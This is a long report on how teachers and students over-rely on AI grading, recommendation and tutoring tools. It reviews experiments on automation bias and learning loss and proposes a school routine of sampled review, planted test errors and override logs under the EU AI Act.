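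When Goulas and Megalokonomou registered the experiment (*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, 2024), they planned for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. The public part of the entry doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks, though the private part may. This matters because the clear result appears in only one half of the experiment. Averaged over both halves, the AI label added roughly 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

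### From marks to mastery estimates

The Greek teachers had an easy job in some ways, because they could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers on a list, and each had only one exercise to consider. But they had little reason to try hard, since no real student would receive the mark. Half of them finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. The experiment can't show whether tired teachers with real students would check more or less carefully.

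People often disagree about what mark is fair. *When LLMs Help* (2026), a case study in a university course on mathematical proofs, found substantial disagreement between a language model's grades and those of teaching assistants. A teacher who disagrees with the software's grade in such a course may have found an error, or may have a different view of what a good proof needs.

Tilda's low mastery estimate most closely resembles a harsh mark, and a false "mastered" label a lenient one. If the Greek result applies here, Mr Brandt would be slightly more likely to accept the low estimate from software than from a colleague. But his screen shows nothing like the list of right and wrong parts, since the low estimate agrees with Monday's answers. The result applies even less well to chatbots, because a reviewer has to judge a reply's wording as well as its facts.

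AI may also be more likely to mark some students too harshly than others. The University of Cambridge reports that AI systems marked university essays too close to the middle of the scale. On average, they scored an essay several points lower if human markers had given it 75 out of 100, and several points higher if human markers had given it 50. Strong students would then depend most on teachers to correct harsh marks.

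### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by trusting AI too little. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether examples of a tutor's praise were effective. The researchers counted praise as effective if it was specific and sincere and credited effort rather than talent. Everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four versions with AI advice. The researchers set the AI to be right 16 times out of 20.

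Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 80%. With AI, the tutors scored between 70% and 73% and the online participants between 74% and 77%. Both groups did slightly better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI on its own.

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the online participants did, but also rejected more of its correct advice. When they saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time and online participants 76%. The reported scores imply that when the verdict was right, tutors still gave the wrong answer about 21% of the time and online participants about 13%. Since the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, the tutors gave more wrong answers overall. At these rates, they would have been more accurate than the online participants only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time.

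The tutors showed little expertise in this task, although the researchers describe the result as a paradox of expertise. Without AI, the tutors scored 69.6%, compared with 71.4% for the online participants. They were also 22 years old on average and didn't know the students, so the result may not apply to experienced teachers judging their own students.

The AI's wrong verdict also accounts for only part of the 66% error rate. The examples were hard, and tutors got 52% of them wrong without advice, so the wrong verdict raised their error rate by about 14 percentage points.

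### When people do better with AI

Some reviewers benefit from AI. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an American university economics course. For each marking criterion, the software assessed whether an essay met it, highlighted the relevant sentences and drafted a comment. Students received only the comments that a teaching assistant added.

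When students revised their essays, the drafts improved by 23 percentage points if the assistant had used AI and by 17 points if the assistant had worked alone. After adjustment for differences such as first-draft quality, the advantage was about 5 points, roughly enough to move an average student to the 70th percentile. But the two groups of students did equally well on a later test, and the assistants spent as much time on feedback with AI as without it.

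The test result is stronger evidence than the draft scores because people marked the test without knowing which group each student was in. The drafts were scored by the same kind of software that had suggested the comments, so students may partly have learned to write what that software scores highly. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of the software's judgements, so the scores are meaningful but not independent of the help students received.

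The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, not far below the rate at which the expert disagreed with the AI. However, the two figures come from different samples, and similar totals don't show that the assistants changed the right judgements. On first drafts, they changed 4.7 judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking criteria, which made the AI more accurate, but the assistants could also have begun to check less.

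The teachers noticed that the AI tended to be strict and preferred it that way, because they found it easier to dismiss a false complaint than to notice a problem the AI had missed. This makes sense for comments on a draft, where an unnecessary complaint leads to a little extra revision. Strictness is riskier for marks and course levels, because an uncorrected harsh error directly harms the student.

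*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers a comparison from legal work. It tested people who used AI advice to check whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a court's decision against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the correct advice helped them more than the wrong advice hurt. On most requirements, they did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, which never happened with the tutors in the praise experiment.

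### What unedited drafts can tell a school

Outside experiments, teachers change little of what AI writes. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on short answers. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, about the same share as the tutors in the Eedi trial, and 57 of the teachers never edited any. Most of the known users were Brazilian teachers.

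Inattention could explain this, but so could two other factors. Some teachers reviewed very few drafts, and someone who edits 22% of drafts on average would leave three in a row unchanged almost half the time. The teachers had also marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote anything, so its drafts often just put their own verdicts into words.

The teachers' edits were mostly cuts. Edited drafts went from 48 words to 41 on average, and their meaning usually changed little. Nobody checked how many drafts contained errors, so we can't tell from the 77.8% whether the teachers missed any.

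Students sometimes catch AI errors that teachers miss. In the classrooms that *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes, many students questioned AI scores, especially when a positive comment came with a low grade. Teachers then explained or adjusted the feedback. A school can encourage this by telling students whom to ask about a score, but that won't help when a score is too high and the student is happy to keep it.

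### Attempts to make people check better

Researchers have tried several changes to the review process. Chen and colleagues varied the explanations that came with the AI's advice, as did *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment outside teaching. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort required, the pay and participants' first impression of the AI. They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures taken from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on diabetes prediction that gave people guidance for reflecting on the AI's explanation.

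| Change | Who took part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for the AI's verdict | Tutors and online participants (Chen and colleagues) | They repeated more of the AI's errors, with no clear change in accuracy |
| Highlighted passages | The same people | No clear effect on repeated errors or accuracy |
| AI-written analyses, all at once or one by one | Participants outside teaching (*From Text to Trust*) | No significant change in accuracy or reliance |
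| Explanations with guided reflection | Participants predicting diabetes (cited in *First Impressions*) | Less over-reliance and better accuracy |
| Having to type the right value after rejecting the AI's | Online participants (Beck and colleagues) | Fewer rejections, both justified and unjustified |
| A bonus for the most accurate 10% | The same people | No meaningful effect |
| Three wrong AI answers at the start | The same people | No more caution afterwards than after three right ones |

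The results for written explanations are the most disappointing, because guidance often asks for them. Tutors repeated 66% of the AI's errors when they saw only its verdict, and 75% when they also saw its reasons. They also took longer with the reasons, at 10 seconds per example instead of 6. Presumably the reasons sounded convincing, because a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong verdict as for a right one.

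This doesn't mean that teachers should get no reasons. Mr Brandt can check three wrong answers from Monday himself, but "Tilda needs to consolidate her understanding of equations" gives him nothing to check. A school should probably ask suppliers for the student's answers behind a recommendation before it asks for a written rationale. However, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from highlighting parts of a text, so showing the evidence may not be enough unless the teacher has to do something with it. That may be why guided reflection worked.

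The result on effort suggests that teachers may miss more AI errors if schools make them justify each override. Half of the participants could reject a figure with one click, and the other half also had to find and type the right one. The second group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for the one-click group). With recommendations, missing more errors would leave more students like Tilda in the wrong unit.

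Recording a reason is still useful when the decision matters. A school can ask the teacher for one short reason whether they accept or reject a course level, so that accepting isn't the easier option. For smaller decisions, Mr Brandt could put a recommendation on hold with one click and explain later. Beck and colleagues go further and suggest that one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

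A log of how long a teacher spent on each output also wouldn't show a school whether the teacher had noticed any errors. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 on screens with a right one. However, those who spent more time on the whole task did catch more errors, after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. The Greek teachers' distrust didn't protect them, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Greek one compares what teachers in general said with what they did, rather than sceptics with enthusiasts. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered the questions about their attitudes, and people can't be assigned to be sceptics, so something else about them may explain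 the difference.

### Judging first, warnings and training

Little evidence supports the common recommendation that teachers form their own view before they see the AI's. The teaching assistants in the economics course said they formed their own view first, but the trial didn't compare them with assistants who looked at the AI's first. Among the trainee teachers who predicted students' grades, the order made no significant difference. *First Impressions* also cites research in which people over-relied on AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment.

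Having teachers make their own choice before they see the AI's recommendations still seems worth trying where, unlike those trainees, they know the students. A school could test this by planting the same unsuitable recommendations in every teacher's list and having half of the teachers write down a unit for each student before opening the list.

Warnings and training have even less support from these experiments. The Greek, tutoring, economics and emissions studies did not compare reviewers who had been warned about automation bias with reviewers who had not. The tutors and the people checking emissions figures were all instructed in the task beforehand, so there is no way to tell what difference the instruction made. The closest thing to a warning was the run of three wrong figures at the start, which should have shown people that the AI made mistakes but did not make them more careful.

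That suggests a general notice on an approval screen, which a supplier might add to satisfy the AI Act, may not work well. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. In August 2026, she and her colleagues were still developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea.

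Another trial could settle part of the question about explanations. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work. Teachers would see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades would be wrong. Unlike the first Greek experiment, this design includes a group that sees no suggested mark. It can also detect whether teachers reject correct AI grades. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results.

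In the emissions experiment, the type of error affected how often participants caught it far more than any change the researchers made to the review process. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. These rates come from a handful of tables and from people without special training, so teachers may do better in their own subject. Even so, a school that plants errors to test its reviewers should include some that look reasonable, such as an easier unit for a student who can already solve the equations.

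## Over-reliance that builds up over time, in students and teachers

Planted errors show whether a teacher catches a wrong output, but over-reliance can develop even when every output is right. The ten solutions Tilda copied from a tutoring chatbot were all correct, but copying them left her less prepared to solve an equation alone.

### How good practice scores can hide a loss

To solve an equation from memory, Tilda has to recall the first step, try it and notice if it goes wrong. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties, because they slow her down during practice but make the steps easier to recall later. A chatbot that supplies the solution removes them. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* reports that unrestricted ChatGPT use impaired long-term retention, probably because students put in less effort.

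Mr Brandt sees ten right answers. If Tilda had typed them into the adaptive quiz, her mastery estimate would have risen. The class then moves on to simultaneous equations, which use the steps she skipped, so she has more reason to ask the chatbot again.

### Three groups in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known test of this, a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

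The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The first group had only notes and a textbook. The second had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and common student mistakes.

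| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

After adjustment for earlier grades and other differences, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. The exam loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

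An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks at why GPT Base did harm. Students seem more likely to have copied its answers than to have learned wrong methods from it. It got the practice problems right only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, but students did no worse in the exam on problems where its reasoning had often been faulty. Most students simply asked it for the answer, and its arithmetic slips, which they should have been able to spot, lowered their practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did. Today's models rarely get school maths wrong, which would raise practice scores further without making students do any more of the work.

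Students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Asking students whether a chatbot helps therefore can't replace testing what they have learned.

Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so this experiment shows an immediate loss, not one that grew over months. It also can't separate the effect of GPT Tutor's hints from that of the teachers' solutions and notes.

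### What the trials of 2026 add

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that adults performed worse on their own after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes with AI. Participants recruited online worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, participants who had access to the AI solved 57% of these last problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

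That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could avoid exclusion by using the AI's answers. A second experiment based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap among the 585 remaining participants shrank to 71% versus 77%. The AI group also skipped problems slightly more often, but this time the difference could easily have been due to chance.

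How people used the AI made more difference than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed, though their pretest scores were similar.

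In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use any AI tool scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Cheating was more common in the AI group and could account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

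These students had an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards, so unrestricted access doesn't always do harm. About half of the students who used it mainly asked for explanations, and about a third had it do the work. The students in this last group wrote better essays while they had AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. Their test scores showed no sign of falling below those of students without AI, although the estimates for such small groups are rough.

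The time limit may explain much of the disagreement with the Turkish result. Students in both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading. At home, Tilda has no such limit and can stop as soon as the tenth solution appears. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about ordinary coursework, where many students use AI to save time. They also compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The overall average was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, and the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the student.

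A chatbot that teaches can be effective. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The AI tutors planned the lessons, held the conversations and wrote the practice problems. But the study excluded sessions with low effort or very fast responses, so the result applies to students who put in effort.

### Six months of homework

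None of these trials followed students long enough to see a habit form. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) did, using 30 months of records from 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county. It compared students' results before and after they started using AI with those of classmates who never used it.

After about six months, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher and the time they spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The exam loss was small in the first month and then grew, presumably because students got better at handing their work to the AI and because gaps in one month's material made the next month's harder. On entrance exams, which cover several years of material, the full loss of 18% to 24% took about two years to appear.

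The study wasn't randomised, so losing interest in school might have led some students both to start using AI and to stop studying. Strömberg and colleagues respond that the two groups' scores had moved together before the first use of AI, and that drops this large were extremely rare among non-users. The size of the loss is still surprising, because homework time fell by less than three hours in a study week of more than 40. The researchers suspect that students were also handing over other work to AI. The finding that scores fell gradually seems more reliable than the 20% estimate.

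AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment didn't show the loss. Their exam scores were similar to those of non-users who spent as long. But after five months of use, 81% of AI users were finishing in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user.

There is also some evidence against a steady build-up. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. That is weak evidence about homework, since using AI in a course designed to include it is quite different from choosing your own tools as a teenager at home. In the Chinese data, the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

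### Whether a literacy lesson helps

A common remedy is to teach students how AI works and where it fails. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use it. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

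| | Read the literacy text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. With so few students, the text could have cut over-reliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13, so the experiment doesn't show that such lessons are useless. The second difference is statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Part of this effect may come from the design, because students who rejected a recommendation could no longer choose its answer, even if they reached it by solving the puzzle themselves.

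A longer lesson that included practice worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French students aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. In the workshop, students predicted whether a prompt would work, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to work on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out important information.

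Workshop students accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group, while both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. When workshop students used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They had become more selective, unlike the Estonian students. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond two days. Students' ratings of their AI skills didn't reliably predict what they did, so a self-rating questionnaire is a poor way to check whether such a lesson worked.

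Neither lesson addressed Tilda's problem, because both taught students to question poor output and her chatbot's solutions were correct. She needs a reason to do the first equation herself. In a review of the evidence, Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools to schools, recommends AI literacy lessons. It also advises introducing AI only after students have mastered the basics of a subject, and limiting copy and paste.

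### Teachers who prepare lessons with AI

Much less is known about over-reliance in teachers. The main experiment comes from a draft paper by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu also worked on the Turkish student experiment. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the teacher experiment followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private Turkish schools for ten weeks in spring 2025. The researchers gave some of the teachers, chosen at random, a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. These teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

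These teachers' students found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger if the teacher had already been a heavy AI user. Average achievement on external exams didn't change, but both achievement and confidence declined among students whose teachers' classes had done worse before the experiment.

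Sungu suspects that weaker teachers used the material unchanged, while stronger ones treated it as a first draft. This is a guess, because the researchers did not visit classrooms or analyse the material. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the experiment measured the effect of one assistant, not of AI in general.

The result applies most directly to quizzes that a teacher drafts with AI, since exercises and exams were among the main uses. It provides little evidence about adaptive quizzes, chatbots or recommenders, where the main worry is a wrong output that nobody checked. A dull worksheet can lower students' interest even if it has no errors. The experiment didn't measure whether teachers checked less as the weeks passed, or whether they became worse at preparing lessons on their own. The result suggests tracking students' interest as well as their marks,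 and looking separately at the classes of less experienced or less successful teachers.

### Signs of over-reliance in students

The most obvious sign is a gap between assisted and unaided work, which Mr Brandt could check by comparing Tilda's homework with a few similar equations done on paper. But the gap can be badly misleading on its own. In the Turkish results, students with GPT Base scored 15 points higher in practice than in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor 33 points higher, yet the GPT Base group had learned less. A large gap shows that a student had a lot of help. To find out whether the help did harm, the teacher has to follow the unaided scores and see whether they drop over time or fall behind those of similar students.

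A five-question paper task is a poor measure of what one student knows. A student who knows 60% of the material will typically score about 22 percentage points too high or too low by chance alone. The average for a class of 28 will typically be off by about 4 points, so the teacher can use it to follow the class from week to week. To judge individual students, the teacher needs results from six such tasks.

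Comparing subjects also helps. In the Chinese data, a student's average across all subjects almost never fell by 20% without AI, but falls that large in a single subject occurred in about 4% of monthly records. A class teacher who compares maths, geography and science results might therefore notice a decline that would not look unusual to a maths teacher alone.

Homework time is another clue to over-reliance, if the platform records it. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) quotes the researchers' advice to "monitor inputs, such as homework time and study effort, rather than outputs". If a student's homework time drops by a third while her marks rise, her teacher has reason to talk to her, although she may just have understood the topic.

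A teacher can use a tutoring chatbot's log to count how often a student asks for a hint or the answer before trying a problem. If Tilda asked first on two of ten problems in September and eight of ten in November, her habits have changed. Requests for answers matter more than requests for hints, since the adults who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had no AI. A student may also ask first because she missed the lesson and doesn't know how to start.

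The last sign is an answer that matches the chatbot's word for word. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a student's text is to the AI's. This suits essays better than equations, because two correct solutions of 3x + 5 = 20 look much the same whoever wrote them. In equations, copied mistakes are stronger evidence of reliance than matching correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), which analysed 315 conversations during university quizzes, classified reliance by whether the AI was right and relevant, whether the student took its advice and whether the final answer was correct. Mr Brandt could use the Estonian design as a class exercise by handing out eight printed chatbot solutions, four of them wrong, and seeing which ones his students accept. He should tell them afterwards which were wrong.

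### When a teacher's overrides fall towards zero

For teachers, the natural thing to count is overrides. Suppose Mr Brandt receives 112 recommendations in four weeks. In September he overrides ten of them, and in January only four. He may have stopped reading, or the software may have improved because it now has months of answers to work with. These invented figures show how both explanations produce the same log:

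| | Wrong recommendations | Share of them he catches | Overrides, including a few mistaken ones | Wrong ones that reach students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 11 | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| January, better software | 2 | 70% | 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| January, less careful reading | 11 | 25% | 4 | 8 |

To tell the two January rows apart, the school needs recommendations whose quality it already knows. A colleague could add ten unsuitable recommendations to Mr Brandt's lists over a few weeks and withdraw any he accepts before a student sees them. He has a 95% chance of finding at least five of the ten if he still catches 70% of errors, but an 8% chance if he catches only 25%. If the product doesn't allow insertions, the colleague can use a printed list with the students' answers attached.

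One teacher's result is too rough to show a gradual decline, since a drop from seven errors caught to four could easily be luck. With six teachers and a total of 60 planted errors a term, a fall from 42 caught to 24 would be hard to put down to luck. The school should tell teachers that it plants errors, even though this may make them more careful than usual, and it shouldn't count the results in their appraisals. The list should also include some surprising but correct recommendations, to show how often teachers reject good ones.

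In double marking, which needs no invented errors, a second teacher takes 30 recommendations that Mr Brandt accepted, looks at each student's work and chooses a unit without seeing what the software proposed. If she disagrees with two of the 30, the software is probably doing well. Twelve disagreements would be worrying, unless two teachers working without software disagree about as often, which the school should check first. She may also overlook the same things as Mr Brandt. For example, if both look only at Monday's typed answers, neither will discover that Tilda kept missing the minus key.

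## Fitting review into a teacher's working week

Planted errors and double marking take up teachers' time, and so does everyday checking. Suppose Mr Brandt teaches five classes of 28 students and the recommender makes one proposal per student each week. Reading all 140 proposals at a minute each would take him 2 hours and 20 minutes, and a minute is barely enough to open a student's quiz answers.

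Mr Brandt can save time by concentrating on the proposals where a mistake would last longest. If six of the week's proposals would change a student's course level, he could spend five minutes on each of these and one minute on each of 20 others that he picks at random, or 50 minutes in all. The remaining 114 proposals would reach students unread. If 5% of the 134 lower-stakes proposals are wrong, that makes about seven a week, and his sample will include one of them on average.

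Tilda's proposal could easily be among those he doesn't read. "Equations: first steps" takes her out of the class's unit for two weeks but doesn't change her course level, so the proposal has only a 15% chance of being in the sample. If ten proposals a week take a student out of the class's unit, spending two minutes on each adds 20 minutes, which seems worth it.

| What Mr Brandt reads | Time per week | Does he read Tilda's proposal? |
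|---|---|---|
| All 140, at one minute each | 2 h 20 min | Yes, for one minute |
| 6 course levels at five minutes, 20 others at one | 50 min | Probably not (15% chance) |
| 6 course levels at five minutes, 10 unit changes at two, 20 others at one | 1 h 10 min | Yes, for two minutes |

Review will take much longer in some weeks. If the tool proposes a course level for every student in June, reviewing the proposals at five minutes each will take 11 hours and 40 minutes. Mr Brandt could read only the proposals that change a level, but he would then miss any student whom the software wrongly keeps at the same level. The school would do better to get the proposals earlier and spread the review over several weeks.

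### The routine, step by step

Mr Brandt ranks the kinds of output before the school year starts, by how long a mistake would last and how easily someone could undo it. This step rests mainly on reasoning, since the experiments on teachers' checking didn't compare tiered review with reading everything. For high-risk tools, it will also have some legal basis from December 2027. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

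A teacher can also move a proposal up the list when it doesn't match the student's marks. The University of Cambridge (2026) suggests that large gaps between AI and human marks could show which work a person should look at again. If Mr Brandt keeps his paper marks in a spreadsheet, he can start with students who have good marks but an easy proposed unit, a group that would probably have included Tilda.

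For the six course levels, Mr Brandt spends two minutes on the student's recent work on paper and writes down a level before he opens the software's proposal and the answers behind it. Jisc, which supports digital technology in British colleges and universities, describes a similar method called dual marking in *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026). It has been running a year-long pilot of AI in marking, in which teachers made notes on a student's work before they saw the AI's feedback. Jisc calls the approach successful but gives no error rates, and experiments so far offer little support for judging first. But judging first takes Mr Brandt almost no extra time, because he has to look at the student's work anyway.

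If the teacher finds no errors in one week's random sample of 20, that proves little. After four such weeks, it is unlikely that more than about 4% of the ordinary proposals are wrong, provided that he recognises the wrong ones. Colleagues can share this work if they use the same software in similar classes. If five maths teachers each read 12 proposals for their own students instead of 20, they have a joint sample of 60 every week and each saves eight minutes.

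Mr Brandt records his reason whenever he overrides a proposal. For Tilda, he might write, "Kept in class unit. Solved two equations at the board, and Monday's errors are all missing minus signs." The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides so that patterns of disagreement lead to changes in the system. If four overrides in a month mention minus signs, someone should check whether the keypad is causing the errors.

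Writing down reasons is professional advice and common sense, but it is not among the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which include keeping logs. Mr Brandt should be able to add the reason later, because people in the emissions experiment rejected fewer wrong figures when rejecting took extra work.

He passes suspected faults to one named person, say Ms Lind, who manages the school's learning platforms. She sees reports from every teacher, so she can tell whether the minus signs are a problem in one class or in the whole school. She also contacts the supplier and follows up if it doesn't answer. The European Commission's guidelines for educators recommend a clear reporting procedure, and the law requires some reporting for high-risk systems. If the school has reason to think that such a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier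 or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. A teacher who has seen one odd proposal can't be expected to judge that alone.

The last step is to suspend the tool when it reaches a limit that the school set in advance. The AI Act requires schools to suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk, and the European Commission advises them in its guidelines to stay open to "stepping back when unintended consequences occur". Neither document sets a numerical limit, so the school's limit is based on reasoning alone.

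Suppose the school can accept 5% of ordinary proposals being wrong. It should then expect four mistakes a month in its four weekly samples, which contain 80 proposals in total. If it sets the limit at nine, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time will reach the limit in only about 2% of months, while one that is wrong 15% of the time will reach it in 87%. These figures assume that Mr Brandt recognises every wrong proposal he reads. If he recognises only 70% of them, the worse tool reaches the limit in 47% of months. Lowering the limit to seven raises this to 75%, and there are still few false alarms.

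The school should hold back all course-level proposals after one wrong level, rather than waiting for seven, if the cause could affect other students, as a wrong answer key could. Teachers also need to know what to do the next morning. Until the supplier has fixed the problem, Mr Brandt's students could all work on the class's unit, with exceptions that he chooses himself.

### What the supplier and the school have to provide

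Steven Swanson, an American engineering teacher, could change his grading software because he had built it. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes how the software could send AI-written grades and comments to students before he had seen them. A student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment. The comment was accurate, but Swanson had never read it. In April 2026 he replaced the automatic return with a dashboard on which he can edit, override or reject each draft.

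Mr Brandt can only ask his supplier for such a dashboard. He needs software that holds consequential proposals until he has decided on them, and lets him change them. He also needs to be able to switch off the recommender while leaving the quiz running. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar.

Teachers should see the AI's reasons on the same screen as its proposal. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, propose that AI tools for teachers ask for the relevant standard, such as a textbook or marking criteria, and show it beside each output. For a recommender, this could mean showing the skills a unit requires next to the student's latest answers. If the evidence is elsewhere and Mr Brandt has to spend two extra minutes finding it for each of the 26 outputs, the 50-minute scheme takes him 1 hour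 and 42 minutes.

He also needs an exportable log of each proposal, the data behind it and the final decision. Without one, Ms Lind has to reconstruct each case from screenshots.

The school has to provide the time for review. If 40 teachers each need 50 minutes a week, the total is more than 33 hours, close to a full-time job. If the school doesn't timetable those hours, teachers will have to review proposals in the evenings or leave them unread. Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and found that private schools gave teachers more support for checking than government schools did. The sample is too small to show how common this difference is. One government-school teacher had classes of 50 to 70 students. A teacher with five classes of 60 would need five hours to spend even one minute on each student.

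Teachers need training as well as time, because checking takes subject knowledge. They also need the authority to reject results themselves. Mr Brandt, for example, will probably reject fewer course levels if he has to ask the deputy head each time. Teachers need both training and authority for ordinary tools as well as high-risk ones.

Even when teachers have a standard and enough time, it may still be unclear who should do the checking. Several government-school teachers in the Pakistani study had answer keys but didn't use AI to mark quizzes, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

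### Does AI save the time that checking takes?

The best evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, has funded two randomised trials. In one, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, which involved 68 schools, science teachers who used ChatGPT with a short guide spent 56 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 82 minutes for teachers who avoided generative AI, a saving of about 25 minutes. A panel that didn't know which group had produced which materials found no apparent loss of quality.

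The later trial tested Aila, a planning assistant built for the English curriculum, with primary teachers in 86 schools during the autumn of 2025. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers with access to it spent about 49 minutes less a week on preparation, and their materials were no worse. These savings are in total preparation time, so they presumably already account for any time spent checking and adapting what the AI wrote.

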